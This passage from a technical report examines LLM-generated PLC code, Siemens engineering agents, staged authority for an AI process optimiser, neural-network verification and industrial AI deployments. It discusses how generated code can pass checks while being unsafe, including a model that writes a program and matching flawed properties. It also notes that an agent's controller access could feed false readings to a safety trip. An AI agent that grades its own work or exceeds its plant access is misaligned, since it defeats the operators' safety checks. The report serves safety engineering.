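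The approved program then has to reach the controller unaltered. Tu and colleagues' system discards all earlier test results after any edit and uses a hash to check that the delivered file matches the version that last compiled. An engineer should also read the program back from the controller after the download and compare it with the approved version.

Many PLCs have a physical key switch. They typically block new programs while the key is in the RUN position, so someone has to turn it at the cabinet before a download. The key doesn't detect errors in the program, and on many models other computers can still change values such as setpoints while it is in RUN. It also doesn't prevent program changes if people leave it in a position that allows downloads. In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders could alter the safety controllers because the controllers' keys were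 in the PROGRAM position.

Downloading a program to the controller can undo a trip. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) demonstrate an assistant on a machine that sorts metal discs. During the download, the engineer chose to delete the controller's latched values, which did no harm there. Deleting them on the vessel's controller would set Tripped back to FALSE. If the level were 3.7 m, the inlet would then open without a reset, even though the model checker had found no fault in the code. Someone should therefore shut the inlet by other means before a download and keep it shut until the new program has passed its first checks.

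### Code that compiles and code that works

Two systems from 2024 established the usual design, in which software tools check a language model's code and send the errors back to it for another attempt. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) used a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, with optional help from an engineer. In tests with a small model factory, the success rate rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several AI agents. Kersting and Benndorf report that this system, using GPT-4o on 23 tasks, had a verifiable rate of 68% on the easy ones and 42% on the medium ones.

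In these studies, "verified" may not mean that the final program was checked. In the version of LLM4PLC that Kim and colleagues tested, the model checker examined a plan written by the language model rather than the final program, so it would miss any mistake made in turning the plan into code.

Some of the highest figures from 2025 measure whether programs compile or are wired correctly, which does not prove that the control logic does what the plant needs. *AutoPLC Generating Vendor Aware Structured Text for Programmable Logic Controllers* reports that over 90% of programs compiled on a benchmark of 914 tasks, at an average cost of $0.13 each. Kersting and Benndorf report that Spec2Control, which draws function block diagrams for ABB controllers, made 98.6% of the required connections correctly in 65 test cases.

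Studies from 2026 measure the difference directly. The table includes CycleGen, Chen and colleagues' method, which generates five programs, repairs those that don't compile and picks one using tests the model wrote beforehand.

| System and tasks | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC, 117 single program blocks | 99.2% | 72.6% | A model checker confirms at least 80% of a task's properties |
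| SemaPLC, 65 plant sections | 89.4% | 52.2 out of 100 | Outputs match a reference program in up to six scenarios |
| CycleGen, 301 tasks | 94.9% | 83.3% | Every output matches a reference program after every cycle |
| GPT-5.5 alone, 100 tasks in PLCWorld | 98.2% (format check only) | 62.7% | A simulated machine completes the task on time |

The SemaPLC and CycleGen figures are averages over seven and eight language models, respectively. The tasks and tests differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking.

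Only the first row involves proof, and its pass mark is lenient. The 117 tasks have 607 properties between them, about five each. A program passes if it satisfies four out of five, even if the fifth is the requirement that the inlet stay shut after a trip. The strict count also treats an inconclusive result as a failure, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct.

The other rows report tests, which cover only the scenarios that somebody ran, but they still show that compiling does not ensure a program is correct or safe. Kim and colleagues ran AutoPLC's programs in their simulated plant. The program compiled in 452 cases, and in 179 of those it failed the task, broke a safety constraint or did both.

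Errors like the vessel's are fairly common. Chen and colleagues examined 157 misbehaving programs and found that 15 had faults in resets or priorities and 14 lost or overwrote a stored state, together 18% of the programs.

Average scores understate the effect of task difficulty. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On the hard motion-control tasks, about 65% of its runs broke a safety constraint. By this standard, a single trip is an easy task, while a program for a whole plant unit is probably a hard one. Models stronger than those in the table have since appeared and may narrow the gap.

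Adding checks seems to help, at least on some tasks. Tu and colleagues found that one model's score for plant sections rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with a review against the specification, 43.7 with a compiler as well, and 54.1 with tests on a running controller. In one task, the setpoint should have been 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. A candidate program compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases, and only the test on a running controller revealed the error. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, none of the four checking systems they adapted consistently beat GPT-5.5 working alone.

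Companies have a strong reason to use generated code. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker KUKA, say that internal projects at the company cut PLC development time by an average of 45%. That figure comes from project reports without a comparison group, and it doesn't measure safety.

### What suppliers' assistants can do

Siemens offers two assistants for TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program its controllers. Siemens' *Engineering Copilot TIA* describes a chatbot that connects to the engineer's local copy of TIA Portal and helps generate PLC code and operator screens. In a company webinar of the same title, Isoketo (2026) says the chatbot also helps generate test code and documentation.

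The newer Eigen Engineering Agent has been generally available since 20 April 2026. *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (Motion and Mechatronics, 2026) describes it as a move from suggesting work to carrying it out "end-to-end". According to a further announcement in Motion and Mechatronics, the agent writes the control software, configures the system and refines its work until it meets set quality benchmarks. An agent that judges its own work still needs an independent check.

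Siemens describes these tools mainly by what they do inside the engineering project, where a mistake cannot yet affect physical equipment. Outside accounts also cover deployment, but they differ on how much of it the copilot does. Kersting and Benndorf list deploying code among its capabilities. A trade report, *Siemens Engineering Copilot for TIA Portal automates PLC code and HMI setup*, says the copilot can import and compile a block the user has accepted, then let the user run it on the target controller. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot* describes a more manual process, in which engineers paste in the code and download it after their own review.

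In both of the more detailed accounts, a person decides when code goes to the controller. The accounts don't establish whether either assistant could download code to a live controller by itself, so an owner should get a written answer from the supplier. Process Online's *Siemens showcases AI that autonomously executes engineering tasks* reports that users can disable the copilot's capabilities individually, which would help if downloading is one of them.

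Some research systems can load programs onto a controller. Kersting and Benndorf's assistant has four levels of access, from chat through code generation and compilation to deployment, and the engineer must confirm each deployment. Tu and colleagues' agent can load programs, run them and force input values, because its tests require this. On a plant network, the same access would let it feed a false level reading to a vessel's safety trip. Such an agent should have access only to a test controller.

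### Whether the specification can be trusted

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and that property may be wrong. The vessel's property has at least two gaps. One is that it stops requiring the inlet to be closed as soon as someone presses reset, so a program can satisfy it and still open the inlet at 3.9 m for as long as a person holds the button. Adding a second property, that the inlet is closed whenever the level is at or above 3.8 m, removes this gap.

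The other gap is sensor failure. If the transmitter's wire breaks, the current drops to zero and the PLC calculates a level of −1 m. The corrected routine then never trips, but it still satisfies both properties because they refer to the calculated level rather than the actual level of the liquid.

Experts make such mistakes too. When PLC engineers first audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues used, they found defects in the pass criteria of 43. They eventually revised 53 tasks.

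The problem is worse if the model that writes the program also writes the properties. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a signal then confirmed that the receiver had it. The model's program treated the signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The properties contained the same error, so the program satisfied them even though the gripper never opened in simulation. Nothing dangerous happened, but a similar error with the outlet valve's position switch could fill the vessel.

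Defenders of generated code reply that checking is easier than writing. A person can compare "the inlet stays closed until someone resets the trip" with the plant's hazard analysis in a minute, and the model checker can then test the property exhaustively, at least for a small program. Kim and colleagues' results give this some support. Programs whose properties were all verified succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety constraints, and the three failures apparently all came from the gripper program. Where verification ran out of time, programs succeeded in 148 of 354 cases and broke constraints in 85. But simple tasks are probably easier both to program and to verify, so the comparison doesn't show how much the proofs contributed.

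The reply is convincing for a single property but much weaker for the whole list, because noticing a missing property takes the same knowledge of the plant as writing the program. Someone who has not seen the generated code should therefore derive the properties from the hazard analysis, though a model can still suggest additions. Chen and colleagues had the model write its tests before the code. Combining tests, repairs and several attempts raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, but they acknowledge that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both the tests and the code.

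### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts the tools that engineers use during development by the harm a faulty tool could do.

| Class | What the tool's output can do | Conventional example | Language-model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the running program | Text editor | Drafts training notes for operators |
| T2 | Can leave a fault undiscovered but cannot create one | Test-coverage tool | Suggests test cases for the trip |
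| T3 | Contributes directly or indirectly to the running program | Compiler | Writes the trip routine |

For T2 and T3 tools, the project has to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For a T3 tool, it also needs evidence, from a record of successful use or from validation, that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler can meet this requirement because the programming language's standard defines what each line means. No comparable document defines the right program for a request in English, and a supplier may replace a hosted model before the model has built up a record of successful use.

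Where that evidence is missing, the standard requires effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. For generated code, the checks described above serve as those measures, so they must not depend on the model that wrote the program. These rules apply to safety-related software such as the trip, which TR 5469 would place at usage level B1, but not to an ordinary flow controller.

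In the same project, one model may write the routine as a T3 tool and suggest its tests as a T2 tool. An assessor should then consider the two uses together, because a single misunderstanding could cause the model to write a fault into the program and omit the test that would have found it.

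## Testing an AI component and widening its authority in stages

Nobody can judge the vessel's optimiser by reading its weights, so engineers have to judge it mostly by its behaviour. They first observe it where a mistake does no harm, then let it affect the vessel a little more at each stage. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Question it answers | Pass criterion | What sends the optimiser back |
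|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Are its setpoints sensible in conditions the plant has already met? | No setpoint breaks the four STPA constraints in a year of records kept out of training | A dangerous setpoint during any recorded disturbance |
| Simulation | Does the level stay within limits when the setpoints take effect? | The level stays below 3.6 m in 299 simulated filter blockages, with the safety filter off | A run that reaches 3.6 m, or evidence that the simulator doesn't match the vessel |
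| Real controllers, simulated plant | Do the messages, checks and fallback work on the actual hardware? | The PLC switches to the fallback in time in 50 out of 50 staged connection failures | One late or missed switch |
| Shadow mode | Does it cope with live data? | 30 days or more, including a start-up and a blockage, and engineers can explain every large disagreement with the setpoint in use | A setpoint that would have broken a constraint |
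| Advice to operators | Do experienced operators find its recommendations sound? | 2,000 recommendations, none of them dangerous | A dangerous recommendation, even if the operator refuses it |
| Limited control | Does the vessel respond as predicted when the optimiser acts? | 90 days at 12 to 18 litres a second, with the level below 3.3 m | The level passes 3.5 m, or the filter changes more than 100 setpoints in a day |
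| Wider control | Does it stay reliable over the full range and in every season? | No final pass, only a yearly review | A trip, a drift alarm or a change to the plant |

A failure can send the optimiser back more than one stage. If engineers retrain it, the new version starts again at replay and must repeat the regression tests.

### From recorded data to live data

Replay takes little effort, and a year of records produces about three million setpoints to examine. But recorded readings don't respond to the optimiser. Suppose the record shows 15 litres a second flowing in and out and a steady level of 3.1 m, and the optimiser outputs an inflow setpoint of 17 litres a second. On the real vessel, that would raise the level by 6 cm a minute, to 3.7 m after ten minutes. In the replay, the next reading is still 3.1 m, so the excess inflow appears harmless at every step.

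A simulation lets the optimiser's setpoints take effect and can produce many rare events. If the optimiser mishandled one blockage in 100, it would have just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 simulated blockages without a failure. At four blockages a year, the real vessel would take 75 years to produce that many. The simulated blockages have to differ in speed, severity and starting level, because 299 identical runs would test only one case.

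A result from a simulated test applies only to the simulator. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real results for a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. A controller trained by reinforcement learning decided when to run two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The PLC kept the low-level control and switched back to a rule-based controller whenever a storage temperature went outside its limits.

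| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | AI, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | AI, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units, hours (longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
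| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The AI did better than the rules on four of the five measures in simulation but on only one in the real factory, even though the simulator had matched measured electricity use to within 6% and gas use to within 5% over a two-day check. The size of the gap is uncertain because the trial lasted only three days and the real runs started from different conditions. But the AI's temperature shortfall was smaller than the rules' in simulation and three times as large in the factory.

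In the next stage, usually called hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real PLC runs its real program while a computer simulates the sensors and the valve. This exposes faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as an optimiser that sends litres a second to a program written for cubic metres a minute. It also tests timing, because a real PLC keeps running while an agent computes its answer, whereas the acetone-plant simulation described earlier paused. Engineers can pull the network cable, freeze the message counter or restart the server in the middle of a blockage, and check each time that the fallback takes over before the vessel leaves the recoverable region.

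Shadow mode then adds live readings, with their delays, gaps and sensor faults. The optimiser's account should have no permission to write to the PLC, because a software "shadow" switch can be set wrongly. Like replay, shadow mode can't show what the optimiser's own setpoints would have done to the level. The criterion in the table requires a blockage because a month will probably pass without one.

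### From advice to control

When the optimiser starts to give advice, its setpoints can affect the vessel for the first time, but only if an operator enters them. At five recommendations an hour, it makes 2,000 in about 17 days. If none is dangerous, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 667 would be dangerous in similar conditions.

That count has to include the recommendations that operators refused. If they refuse 20 bad ones and the vessel runs perfectly, the vessel's record shows how well the operators and the optimiser work together, not how the optimiser would do alone.

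Under limited control, the optimiser can act within a narrow range without the operator's approval. After 90 days, the owner might extend the range of flows, then the permitted level, then the hours, with a review before each step. If the owner changed several limits at once and the filter began to intervene more often, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Each extension also takes the optimiser into conditions where it has no operating record. For example, three months of operation at 12 to 18 litres a second provide little evidence of how it will perform at 22.

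### Why testing alone cannot establish high reliability

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of r an hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers need a test so long that a unit failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−rt) = 0.05

t = ln 20 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for one unit |
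|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵, the SIL 1 limit in continuous operation | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶, the SIL 2 limit | 3,000,000 | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3,000,000,000 | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test makes it longer. For 10⁻⁵, the total rises from 34 to about 54 years.

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a target of 10⁻⁹ an hour for some safety-critical systems prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. There they argued that such requirements often lie near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that neither reliability growth models nor separately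 programmed versions of the same software remove the problem.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. But another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

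Demonstrating a modest level of reliability can still be useful. No owner will wait 30 years to confirm the 0.1 demands a year first assumed for the vessel's trip. But if the owner builds the SIS to cope with one demand a year, the optimiser's failure rate has to be no more than about 10⁻⁴ an hour, and four vessels could provide the evidence in ten months. Testing is therefore sufficient only if the plant is designed to tolerate fairly frequent optimiser failures.

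### Pooling units and changing versions

Those ten months depend on pooling, which means adding up the hours of several units. Pooled this way, 35 vessels could reach 300,000 hours in about a year. Pooling is valid if all the units run the same version in similar conditions, and if the test conditions resemble those in which people will rely on the result.

Pooling operating records from a group of vessels is hard to justify unless they run under similar conditions, because a model's errors are mostly systematic. If 34 vessels receive clean liquid and one receives sludge, the pooled record mostly measures how the optimiser behaves when nothing blocks. The average could look excellent even if the optimiser mishandled every blockage on the 35th vessel. Engineers should therefore count difficult events across the group as well as operating hours.

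A new version weakens the earlier record, because those hours were logged with weights that are no longer in use. If the owner retrains every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. A month without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 240 hours, or one every ten days. Even 35 vessels running the same version without a failure would rule out only rates above about 10⁻⁴ an hour before the next retraining.

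The old version's record still has some value after a change. A new version that differs only slightly will probably behave similarly in most conditions, and years of good operation are also evidence about the sensors, the network and the PLC. But it is hard to decide how much of the record applies to the new version. Version 8 of the vessel's model handled blockages better than version 7 but handled start-up worse, and no number of good start-ups with version 7 would have predicted that.

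### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification avoids the long wait by checking the neural network itself. A verifier takes the weights, a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet. It may prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, find an input that breaks it, or fail to reach an answer.

A network with two artificial neurons is enough to show the method. Flows are in litres a second and levels in metres:

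a = 3.6 − level, or zero if that is negative

b = level − 3.4, or zero if that is negative

setpoint = outflow + 10 × (a + b) − 3

Suppose engineers want to prove that the setpoint never exceeds the outflow at levels from 3.4 to 3.6 m. Over that range, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2. The simplest verifier treats them as unrelated, so it allows for a sum as high as 0.4, which would put the setpoint 1 litre a second above the outflow. This bound is too loose to settle the question, so the verifier splits the range at 3.5 m. In the lower half, a is at most 0.2 and b at most 0.1, so the setpoint can't exceed the outflow. The upper half gives the same result, so the property holds at every level in the range, including those that testing would miss.

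The constraint from the hazard analysis also covers higher levels. At 3.8 m, a is zero and b is 0.4, so the network sets the inflow 1 litre a second above the outflow, and the verifier reports that level as a counterexample. Replaying the plant's records would miss this fault if they stopped at 3.6 m.

Stronger tools calculate tighter bounds, but many still split the problem into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems given to 13 such tools. One set, on the stability of neural controllers, used a network with only 275 parameters. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters in a set on certificates for control systems, and 203,000 in a set on approximating a controller. The time limit averaged 27 seconds per problem for the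 smallest of these networks and 15 minutes for the largest.

The same competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but image problems usually cover only small changes to one picture. Its inclusion therefore doesn't show that a tool could check a network of that size over a plant's whole operating range. A small network that reads only level and outflow is a realistic candidate for verification, but one that reads 200 sensors probably isn't yet.

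The verifier may also be wrong. Competition rules deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. The second-place tool came from two months of work with an AI coding assistant, which is a reason to confirm an important proof with another tool. Rounding can also matter, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Engineers should ask for a margin, such as a setpoint at least 0.1 litres a second below the outflow.

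To prove that the level will stay within limits, the verifier needs a model of the vessel as well as the network. Detailleur and Wahby (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that even with a single neuron, deciding whether the whole loop settles is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

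Researchers have proved that neural controllers can stabilize small systems. They do this by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step as the plant approaches its target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtained such a proof for a simulated system with three state variables, within a stated region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trained the controller and the function together to enlarge the region where the proof holds, and left systems with more variables to future work.

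None of these proofs can show that the plant model is right. If sludge has reduced the vessel's cross-section from 2.0 to 1.6 m², the level rises 25% faster than the model assumes. A proof about level readings also doesn't cover a transmitter that reads low. But after retraining, engineers can rerun the verifier in minutes or hours, whereas an operating record takes years to rebuild.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

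The best-known case of an AI controlling valves directly is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

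Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese company that supplied the AI and the plant's control system, described the preparation in a joint announcement with JSR. The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train the AI by reinforcement learning. They then tested the AI on past operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred, and on live data. The tests on live data covered stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions.

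Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, reports that operators also typed the AI's valve positions into the control system themselves. Before handing over control, the companies kept the existing interlocks and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The published steps resemble the vessel's stages, except that simulation comes before the replay of past data. This order suits a model that learned in a simulator, because the past data are new to it. Neither account mentions a test with real controllers and a simulated plant.

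The AI controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies reported that all the product met its specification and that basically nobody had to intervene. In the customer story, staff recall that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They could have returned to normal control at any time.

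ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system kept control stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. According to the customer story, the AI is still in routine use and holds the level within 5% of its target.

The trial can't support the claim by one member of staff there that the AI is 100% reliable. Even if nothing failed in those 840 hours, the trial rules out only failure rates above one every 280 hours, or about one every 12 days.

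It is also unclear which model produced the record. The 2023 announcement claims that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but according to the customer story, a new version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if the announcement refers to a later shutdown, or means only that the old model would still have worked. If the version did change, the 35 days and the following year are records of different versions.

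### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases. The company trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and extended their control in three phases. The agents work within a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

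In the best documented recent deployment, AI models recommend operating conditions but do not set them. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses the models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. They combine machine learning with process equations and draw on more than a million precomputed simulations. Company researchers described the method in a journal in October 2026. In late 2024, operators received a dashboard based on the models, and daily steam use in one distillation process was 6% lower on average afterward. Operators review each recommendation before they change anything, and the company is still developing a way to send recommendations to the control system automatically.

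| Site | Authority of the AI | Reported result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Direct control of two valves | 40% less steam than manual control | Supplier and plant owner jointly |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Direct control of acid gas removal | 10% to 15% less amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam, about 5% less power | Supplier alone; the Aramco executive it quotes gives no figures |
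| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Advice to operators | 6% less steam in one process | The owner's researchers, in a journal |

The claim that Yokkaichi was a world first is based on a survey by Yokogawa and a later search of public sources by a market-research firm, so an unpublicised earlier case could exist. Companies with an interest in the result reported all the savings figures. Only two of the figures have a known baseline, and both compare the AI with earlier or manual operation, not with a similar unit running without AI over the same period.

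These accounts contain even less information about safety. None gives the number of times an interlock acted, a fallback took over or an operator switched the AI off. Without those counts, another plant's owner cannot estimate how often to expect the AI to fail, though they can still learn from Yokkaichi how to organise the stages.
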